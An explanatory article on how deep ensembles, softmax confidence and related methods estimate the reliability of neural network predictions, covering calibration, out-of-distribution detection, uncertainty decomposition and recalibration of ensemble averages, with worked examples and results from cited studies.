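# Deep ensembles and nearest-neighbour methods for judging when a neural network's prediction can be trusted

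## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and how both are measured

In machine learning, uncertainty estimation means attaching a number to each prediction to show how far to trust it. It is needed because a neural network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even an input that resembles nothing in its training data. A network trained to tell skin lesions apart will return a diagnosis for a photograph of a carpet. A warning with the diagnosis would let a doctor step in.

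Two families of methods are meant to supply that warning. Deep ensembles train several networks and compare their answers, while nearest-neighbour methods compare the input with stored training examples. This section begins with a simpler alternative to both, an estimate that every classifier already produces.

### From an input to a confidence

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the first list holds the pixel values. The list that comes out of a chosen layer, usually one near the end of the stack, is the input's feature vector. From the last feature vector the network computes one score per class (a "logit"), and the softmax function turns the K scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

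$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of them, here 0.67, is the softmax confidence.

Confidence is the natural first estimate of whether a prediction is correct, because it needs no extra computation and the usual training loss rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made it the standard comparison for later methods. They measured how often a correctly classified test image had higher confidence than a misclassified one. It did in 97% of pairs on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), where chance would give 50%. CIFAR-10 images also had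 higher confidence than photographs of scenes in 95% of pairs.

The digit classifier's average confidence was 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it misclassified. These probabilities were badly inflated, although their ordering still carried information. The ordering was less informative when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, confidence distinguished newspaper words from blog words only 61% of the time, and it averaged 93% on the blog words.

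### Why confidence fails far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the inflation has no limit for a large class of networks built with the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

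Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t traces a ray away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in a single region. From there, every score changes at a constant rate as t grows. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the top score and the others keeps widening, and the softmax confidence tends to one. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no region gives two classes identical weights.

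Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5t. The confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5t}}$$

which comes to 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. Between the first figure and the last, no evidence for the winning class has arrived. The input has merely moved ten times further out. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect: with a divisor of 4, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at t = 80.

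Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a real image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The proof explains a tendency towards high confidence, but the evidence that this tendency does harm on images is experimental. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images and looked for the smallest factor that brought the confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still got a confidence above 95%, depending on the training set.

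### Three tasks for one number

People use softmax confidence and its alternatives for three purposes, which are easy to confuse because each involves reading a single number.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. This matters when the probability enters a calculation, such as weighing the cost of a treatment against the chance that the patient needs it. Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average, while the gap for an older five-layer design was under 5. They suggest that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly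 can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident, so further training raises its confidence.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one constant T, which they choose on held-out data. It cut the calibration error of the 110-layer network to 1.3 points without changing any predicted class. Scaling also helps when comparing models, because general overconfidence can hide other differences between them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore reports results with and without it. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test data come from the same source as the training data, so their remedy is designed for familiar inputs.

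Catching misclassified inputs requires wrong answers to get lower confidence than right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Squaring every confidence would ruin a classifier's calibration without affecting how well it separates the two.

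Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 is an ordinary member of any collection of handwritten digits, but a classifier will probably get it wrong, so an error detector should flag it and an OOD detector should not. A letter Q belongs to no digit class, but the network can still classify it as a 0 with high confidence. If a system refuses to answer in both cases, one score can be enough. It needs two if it handles the cases differently, for example by sending ambiguous digits to a human reader and stray letters back to the sorting office.

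### New classes and changed conditions

Inputs can be unfamiliar in ways that call for opposite responses. When an input belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on, every answer it can give is wrong, so it should decline to answer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as catching inputs that differ in meaning from the training classes, for which the model should therefore make no prediction. It distinguishes this from open-set recognition, where the experimenter splits one dataset by class, trains on some of the classes and treats the rest as unknown.

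Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the set of classes. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Refusing to classify it may well discard a correct answer, so it is better for confidence to fall in step with accuracy as the blur gets worse. Researchers therefore use different tests for covariate shift and OOD detection. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists collections such as CIFAR-10-C, which contain familiar images with corruptions of increasing severity, separately from the pairs of unrelated datasets used for OOD detection.

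The literature does not consistently distinguish unfamiliar inputs from inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. One out-of-distribution (OOD) test by Hendrycks and Gimpel uses a classifier trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and treats reviews of other products as OOD. Those reviews are also favourable or unfavourable, so the classifier may label them correctly. A detector therefore scores higher on this test by rejecting inputs that the classifier could have handled.

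Inputs from new classes can be near-OOD, meaning they closely resemble the training data, or far-OOD, meaning they are plainly different. For a classifier trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near-OOD and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a dispute

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, adding another million digits to the training set would not settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little relevant data, as when a network trained only on digits is given the letter Q. Distinguishing the two can help decide when collecting more labels is worth the money. It also matters for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which should respond only to epistemic uncertainty. The average of several networks' predictions can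 be uncertain for either reason, so much research has gone into methods for separating the total uncertainty into these two parts.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than by guessing, even though a coin toss is the standard example of chance. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that recording an additional feature of each example can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

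Some critics go further and doubt that the terms have settled meanings. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that researchers have used "epistemic" for densities, variances and amounts of information, which are different quantities and need not rise and fall together. *Position* (2025), a critique of the same dichotomy, describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which make contradictory predictions with complete certainty. The learner has the most epistemic uncertainty possible if the term means disagreement between models, but almost none if it means the number of models not yet ruled out.

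*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the example that applies most directly to unfamiliar inputs. A fair coin is flipped once and the result is hidden. Labels can be observed at two places. At place 0 each label is a fresh coin flip, independent of the hidden result, and at place 1 every label equals the hidden result. All the training data come from place 0, and the task is to predict the label at place 1. The uncertainty about that label is entirely epistemic, since anyone who saw the hidden coin would have none. A billion more training examples from place 0 would not change it, but a single label from place 1 would remove it. The usual textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove is therefore false unless one specifies which data. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty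 as a modelling convention, which seems the safest way to use it.

### Measuring the quality of a confidence

The measures in common use fall into those that grade probabilities and those that grade an ordering.

A proper scoring rule grades probabilities in such a way that a forecaster gets the best average grade by stating the true ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use two of them. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the class that turned out to be correct. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the truth:

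$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(t_k - p_k)^2$$

with t equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some writers omit the division by K, which makes their figures larger. For both measures lower is better.

If a forecast gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the NLL is 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.05. If the third class is correct, they are 2.30 and 0.45. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 2/K. A proper score favours forecasts that match the true probabilities. For example, if an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61 and a forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.76, though both have the same accuracy.

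Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences in proportion to the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 85 are right, while another 100 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each group by its size, is 0.05. The result depends on how predictions are divided into bins. ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, so a low value needs to be read alongside a second measure. For example, a classifier that always reports 0.8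 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help separate its right predictions from its wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure OOD detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score, such as one minus the softmax confidence, than a random ID input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The percentages from Hendrycks and Gimpel above are AUROC values, both for detecting errors and for detecting OOD inputs.

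AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but anyone who deploys a detector has to pick one. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. If 30 out of 100 OOD inputs are accepted at that threshold, the FPR95 is 30%, and lower is better. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use, a weakness of AUROC that Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If only 1 input in 100 is OOD, this detector will raise 565 alarms in 10,000 inputs, and 495 of them will be false.

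The same detector can look much better on one measure than on the other. The table gives results from Hein and colleagues for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with softmax confidence as the detector. The last two columns are for a version they trained to give low confidence on noise images, including noise they had adjusted to raise the confidence.

| Input | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean confidence, noise-trained | FPR95, noise-trained |
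|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (ID) | 0.949 | – | – | 0.948 | – |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% | 0.764 | 71.1% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% | 0.263 | 11.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% | 0.100 | 0.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 | 100% | 0.112 | 0.8% |

Although the AUROC on house numbers is 0.85, 78 of every 100 house-number images still pass as familiar. The ordinary network is also more confident on noise than on CIFAR-100 photographs, so far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. Training on noise fixes the problem for noise and most of it for house numbers, but does not help with CIFAR-100. Detecting near-OOD inputs requires information beyond the output of a single network.

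### Two places to look for more information

One way to judge whether a prediction can be trusted is to compare the predictions of several networks. Networks of the same design that start from different random weights will fit the training data about equally well, but they may extrapolate differently because the data don't determine their predictions elsewhere. If two networks assign a confidence of 0.99 to opposite classes, the average for each class is 0.5, which reveals uncertainty that neither network's confidence shows alone. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed this as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. It works only to the extent that the networks differ on unfamiliar inputs, and networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes.

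Another approach is to look up similar training examples and see how close they are and which labels they carry. Besides their theorem on ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues studied classifiers whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. They proved that far from all of those points, where every bump shrinks towards zero, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. This is what one would want from a classifier with no evidence, and it gives a reason to expect distance to be useful. Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, though, because shifting a picture slightly to one side changes nearly all of them. Neighbour methods therefore measure distance between feature vectors, so they depend on the network keeping unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones when it computes those vectors.

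## Training a deep ensemble and measuring its disagreement

A deep ensemble consists of M networks, called members, and its prediction is the average of their predicted probabilities.

Researchers combined networks to make fewer errors long before they did so to estimate uncertainty. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to reduce the errors that remain after tuning a classifier's design. For networks that predict a number, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much averaging helps:

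$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m - \bar f)^2$$

Here f_m is the output of member m, f̄ is the average output and y is the true value. If three networks output 2, 3 and 4 and the true value is 5, their squared errors average 4.67. The squared error of their average is 4, and the difference of 0.67 is the variance of the three outputs.

Calculating this variance does not require y, so it can be done for a new input whose true value is unknown. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average squared error is always at least as large as the variance, so a large variance is a reliable sign of error. A small variance does not guarantee a small error. Three networks that all output 3 have a variance of zero, but they still miss the true value by 2.

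### The recipe

The method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
2. Create M networks with different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the full training set, shuffling the examples separately for each.
4. Optionally, add a slightly altered "adversarial" copy of each training example.
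5. To make a prediction, run the input through every member and average the probabilities.

Most classifiers already meet the requirement in step 1, because the usual cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The members do not interact during training, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. An ensemble of M members needs M times the computation and storage of a single network, both in training and in use.

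Step 4 makes predictions change more smoothly around the training points. It moves each input x a small distance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, y)\bigr)$$

The network then trains on both x and x′ with the same label y. The recommended ε is 1% of the range of each input, or 2.55 for pixel values between 0 and 255. Adversarial training improved the results on MNIST digits at every ensemble size. On house numbers (SVHN), it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not strictly necessary, and the later experiments described below use ensembles without it.

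### Why every member gets all the data

An older way to make the members of an ensemble differ is bagging, which gives each one its own random sample of the training set. The sample has as many examples as the original set, N, but because each draw is made from the whole set, some examples appear several times and others not at all. The probability that a given example appears at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

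With bagging, each member would train on about 31,600 different images from a training set of 50,000. Bagging suits learners that would otherwise all arrive at the same solution. Neural networks have many possible solutions, and random starting weights and data order are enough to lead them to different ones. Bagging therefore deprives each network of more than a third of the distinct examples to create variety the ensemble would have had anyway. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it, performance got worse.

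Cross-validation produces a similar kind of ensemble. It divides the training data into, say, five parts called folds, and trains five networks, each on a different set of four folds, so that each can be tested on the fold it has not seen. Krogh and Vedelsby had hoped that leaving out different examples would improve an ensemble by making its members disagree more. In their main experiment, five small networks learned a square wave from 200 examples. Leaving out 40 examples per network gave the same error as leaving out none. In other set-ups, leaving examples out sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

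The question has become a practical one in medical imaging. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in scans, trains five networks by cross-validation as standard and averages their predictions. Their disagreement can be measured without training any more networks, and many researchers use it as an estimate of uncertainty. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 studies of uncertainty in image segmentation. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation folds.

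Kirscher and colleagues trained both kinds of five-member ensemble on three datasets: 19 pelvic MRI scans, 89 abdominal CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina. The outlines were almost equally accurate. On the retina photographs, for example, the overlap with the experts' consensus was 93.1% for the folds and 93.2% for the deep ensemble. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, with an error of 16.7 points against 19.3 for the folds on the MRI scans, 18.3 against 19.6 on the CT scans, and 17.9 against 19.9 on the photographs.

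Disagreement between deep ensemble members also identified badly outlined scans slightly better, but these differences were not statistically significant. On the CT scans and photographs, the fold ensembles' uncertainty matched slightly more closely the places where human experts disagreed. Neither kind of ensemble was consistently better on scans from other hospitals or with unusual anatomy.

A fold member may be uncertain about a rare structure simply because the only examples of it were in the fold left out of its training data. Kirscher and colleagues therefore recommend deep ensembles for deciding which scans a doctor should review. Their experiment does not fully separate this explanation from the effect of training on more data, because each deep ensemble member trained on all the data and each fold member on only 80%. A third ensemble, whose members all trained on the same 80%, would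 have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The averaged prediction can be uncertain because every member is uncertain or because the members contradict one another. Entropy makes it possible to separate the two. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum of ln K when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

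Let p_{m,k} be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average over members. Writing out one of the two averages in the entropy of the averaged prediction gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\ln \bar p_k$$

Since ln p̄_k equals ln p_{m,k} minus ln(p_{m,k}/p̄_k), this separates into

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\ln\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

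The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' own predictions, and the rest is the disagreement. The inner sum over k is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a member's prediction from the average prediction, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative and is zero only if they are identical, so the disagreement is zero exactly when all members make the same prediction.

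Suppose all five members of an ensemble give the first of two classes a probability of 0.5 for some input. The average is also 0.5, so the total entropy and each member's entropy are both ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and the disagreement is zero.

For another input, the members give the first class probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01. The average and the total are again 0.5 and 0.693. But the members' entropies are 0.056, 0.199, 0.693, 0.199 and 0.056, which average 0.240. The disagreement is 0.693 − 0.240 = 0.453 nats. Someone who saw only the averaged probabilities could not tell the two inputs apart. The usual reading is that the uncertainty is aleatoric when all members give 0.5 and mostly epistemic when they favour opposite classes.

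Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the members' KL divergences from the average prediction, while the formula above takes the mean of those divergences. Their figure is therefore M times larger, or 5 × 0.453 = 2.26 nats in the example. This difference matters when comparing numbers from different papers. The sum also grows with M even if the pattern of predictions stays the same.

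The mean depends less strongly on M. It cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 nats for five members, regardless of the number of classes. Its expected value also rises as members are added, because a few networks show only part of the variety that many would. A threshold chosen for an ensemble of five is therefore not valid for an ensemble of ten.

The decomposition also depends on averaging probabilities. Some implementations average the members' scores (logits) instead, which gives more weight to confident members. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.745, but averaging the logits gives 0.909. The entropy of the logit-averaged prediction is 0.306 nats, lower than the members' average entropy of 0.375, so subtracting the members' average would give a negative "disagreement".

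Averaging logits is sometimes the better rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that for two classes it is exactly right when two sources report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Suppose one source has evidence for odds of 4 to 1 but reports 16 to 1, while the other has no evidence and reports even odds. Averaging their log-odds gives the correct odds of 4 to 1, while averaging their probabilities gives only 0.72, or about 2.6 to 1. This case assumes that each source has separate evidence, whereas the members of a deep ensemble have all trained on the same examples.

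### Ensembles that predict numbers

A network that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, usually outputs one number and trains to minimise its squared error. In a deep ensemble each member m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ²_m, so that it can also express how noisy it expects the answer to be. The loss for a true value y is the NLL of a normal distribution:

$$\frac{\ln \sigma_m^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}$$

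A network could make the second term small by always predicting a large variance, but that would increase the first term. It does best by predicting a large variance only where its errors are large.

The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the members' normal distributions. Its mean is the average of their means, written μ̄, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\bar\mu^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

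As with entropy, the total variance is the average of the members' own variances plus a measure of how much they differ, which here is the variance of their means. If three members predict means of 2, 3 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the average mean is 3, the average variance is 1 and the variance of the means is 2/3, so the total is about 1.67.

A common shortcut is to train several ordinary networks on squared error and use only the variance of their outputs. In the example, this would give 0.67, which leaves out the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested both approaches on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and found that the shortcut estimated uncertainty worse than networks that learned their own variance.

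For convenience, they replace the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. This is reasonable when the members' means are close together. If two members predict 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the replacement is centred on 5, which is very unlikely under either member's prediction. Its variance of 26 still signals a problem, but its most probable value is no longer a useful prediction.

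### The first tests and the number of members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A single network put the wrong class first for 22.2% of test images. An ensemble of two reduced this to 20.5%, five to 19.1% and ten to 18.7%. The NLL fell from 0.959 for one network to 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. On both measures, five members achieved almost 90% of the improvement that ten did, with half the computation. These results do not establish whether disagreement between the members produces the improvement.

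They also tested ensembles on classes missing from the training data by showing letters from the NotMNIST collection to networks trained on MNIST digits. As they added members, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose on letters but stayed low on digits. The members agreed most on the letter I, presumably because it looks like a 1.

The main competitor was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. It remained highly confident about some of the letters. When digits and letters were mixed together, many of its most confident answers were wrong, and the ensemble did much better. Networks trained on SVHN house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern. So did an ImageNet classifier trained only on dogs and tested on pictures of other things, although that test compared only ensembles of different sizes. The evidence is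 all histograms and curves, without AUROC or FPR95 values, so it is hard to compare with later results.

The regression tests compared an ensemble of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout and with probabilistic backpropagation, a method that estimates a distribution over a network's weights, on ten standard datasets. The ensemble had the lowest NLL on eight datasets and was within 0.02 of the best on the other two. However, its root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error, was higher than dropout's on eight datasets, although the margins of error mostly overlapped. On data about the drag of yachts, the ensemble's NLL was 1.18 against 1.55 for dropout, but its RMSE was 1.58 against 1.11.

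Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which rewards a good estimate of the whole distribution and not just its centre. Squared error may therefore be better for a user who needs only the best single number. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also took the competitors' figures from earlier papers without rerunning those methods, so small differences are less reliable.

### Performance under growing shift

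Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studying what happens as inputs gradually move away from the training data. They corrupted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. They also used a dataset of 37 million online advertisements from the company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether someone clicks, and imitated change over time by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

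The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the methods, where lower is better. Each dataset has many corrupted versions, and the quartiles show how a method does on the easier, typical and harder ones.

| Dataset and quartile | Single network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
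| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, lower | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

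On images, ensembles have an advantage mainly when the corruption is severe. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar data, does about as well on mildly corrupted images and takes almost no extra computation, but its error grows quickly as the corruption gets worse. The ensembles were also the most accurate on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 their median Brier score was 0.299, compared with 0.425 for a single network and 0.349 for dropout.

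An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or severe corruption. This makes size a less likely explanation, but a network with twice as many filters is still smaller than ten networks. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 members. Larger ensembles did better, but five members gave most of the gain, as in the earlier ImageNet result.

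The advertising data are an exception, because ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network, although they were best at ranking adverts by the chance of a click at most levels of change. Dropout also had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight, was the best method on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but it was difficult to get working on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not carry over to other datasets, which is a reason to give the early MNIST results less weight.

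Every method, including ensembles, got worse as the shift increased. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria received a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 unknown ones. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Calibrating the average

Calibrating each member before averaging can leave the ensemble underconfident. Suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The members' confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8. The averaged prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, so the ensemble's confidence is only 0.6. The ensemble's confidence can equal the members' average confidence when they all prefer the same class, but can never exceed it.

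Averaging usually raises accuracy, because it corrects some of the members' mistakes. If the members are right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and averaging raises accuracy to 84% and lowers confidence to 0.77, the ensemble is underconfident by 7 points. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) proved that if the members' average confidence matches their accuracy over a whole dataset, and the same is true of the ensemble, then the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. An ensemble of calibrated members that improves accuracy must therefore be underconfident overall.

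The same effect is helpful when the members are overconfident, as ordinary neural networks tend to be. If the members in the example had an average confidence of 0.90, averaging might lower it to 0.87, much closer to the accuracy of 84%. This explains why early studies found that ensembles improved calibration. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show for two classes how large the change is. They measure overconfidence by the Brier score minus the value it would have if the stated probabilities were correct. With equal weights, their formula simplifies to

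$$\text{overconfidence of average} = \text{average overconfidence} - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{variance of members' probabilities}\bigr]$$

where the expectation E is an average over inputs. The more the members differ, the further averaging pushes the ensemble towards underconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery demonstrated both sides of this on CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
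| Individual members | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these members | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Members calibrated one by one | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of calibrated members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average, calibrated afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members one by one made the ensemble's calibration error more than twice as large as doing nothing. Calibrating after averaging gave the best NLL and kept the higher accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery call this "pool-then-calibrate". It applies temperature scaling to the averaged probabilities:

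$$p^*_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

One chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out examples. A T below 1 raises confidence. For example, T = 0.5 changes an average of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The predicted class stays the same, as with a single network. The best T was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, whereas an overconfident single network needs a T above 1 to lower its confidence.

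Underconfidence was worst for members trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks less confident. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 13.9% for fifteen. The Brier score still improved, from 0.464 to 0.432, so the higher ECE did not mean that the extra members made the predictions worse overall. Recalibrating the average of the fifteen networks' predictions reduced the ECE to 3.2%.

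It is most important to judge the temperature by the ensemble's prediction. Wu and Gales scaled each member before averaging but chose the temperatures to suit the average, and on CIFAR-100 this worked almost as well as scaling after averaging. Their best-performing design had an ECE of 3.2% without scaling, 1.9% with scaling before averaging and 1.8% with scaling after. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling before averaging allows individual members to be checked but can change which class the ensemble predicts.

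Averaging and temperature scaling do not always improve calibration. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, averaging made the predictions underconfident and temperature scaling corrected this. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) reports that averaging alone improved calibration more reliably than temperature scaling did, and that scaling the averaged predictions had inconsistent effects. An ensemble that is already well calibrated gains little from scaling, so it is worth measuring calibration first.

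Recalibration also requires labelled examples that no member has trained on. Holding them out is a small exception to the rule that members should get all the data, because fitting one parameter does not take many examples. Rahaman and Thiery found that fitting T to the training set did not work, but they used as few as 50 held-out examples.

A temperature chosen on familiar data may not suit changed conditions, as Ovadia and colleagues found for single networks. Raising an ensemble's confidence to fit familiar data could leave it overconfident on shifted data. In the one shifted test that Rahaman and Thiery report, on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, recalibration instead reduced the ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. But those members had trained with mixup on only 1,000 images and were very underconfident before recalibration. For a less underconfident ensemble, the chosen temperature also needs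 testing on shifted data.

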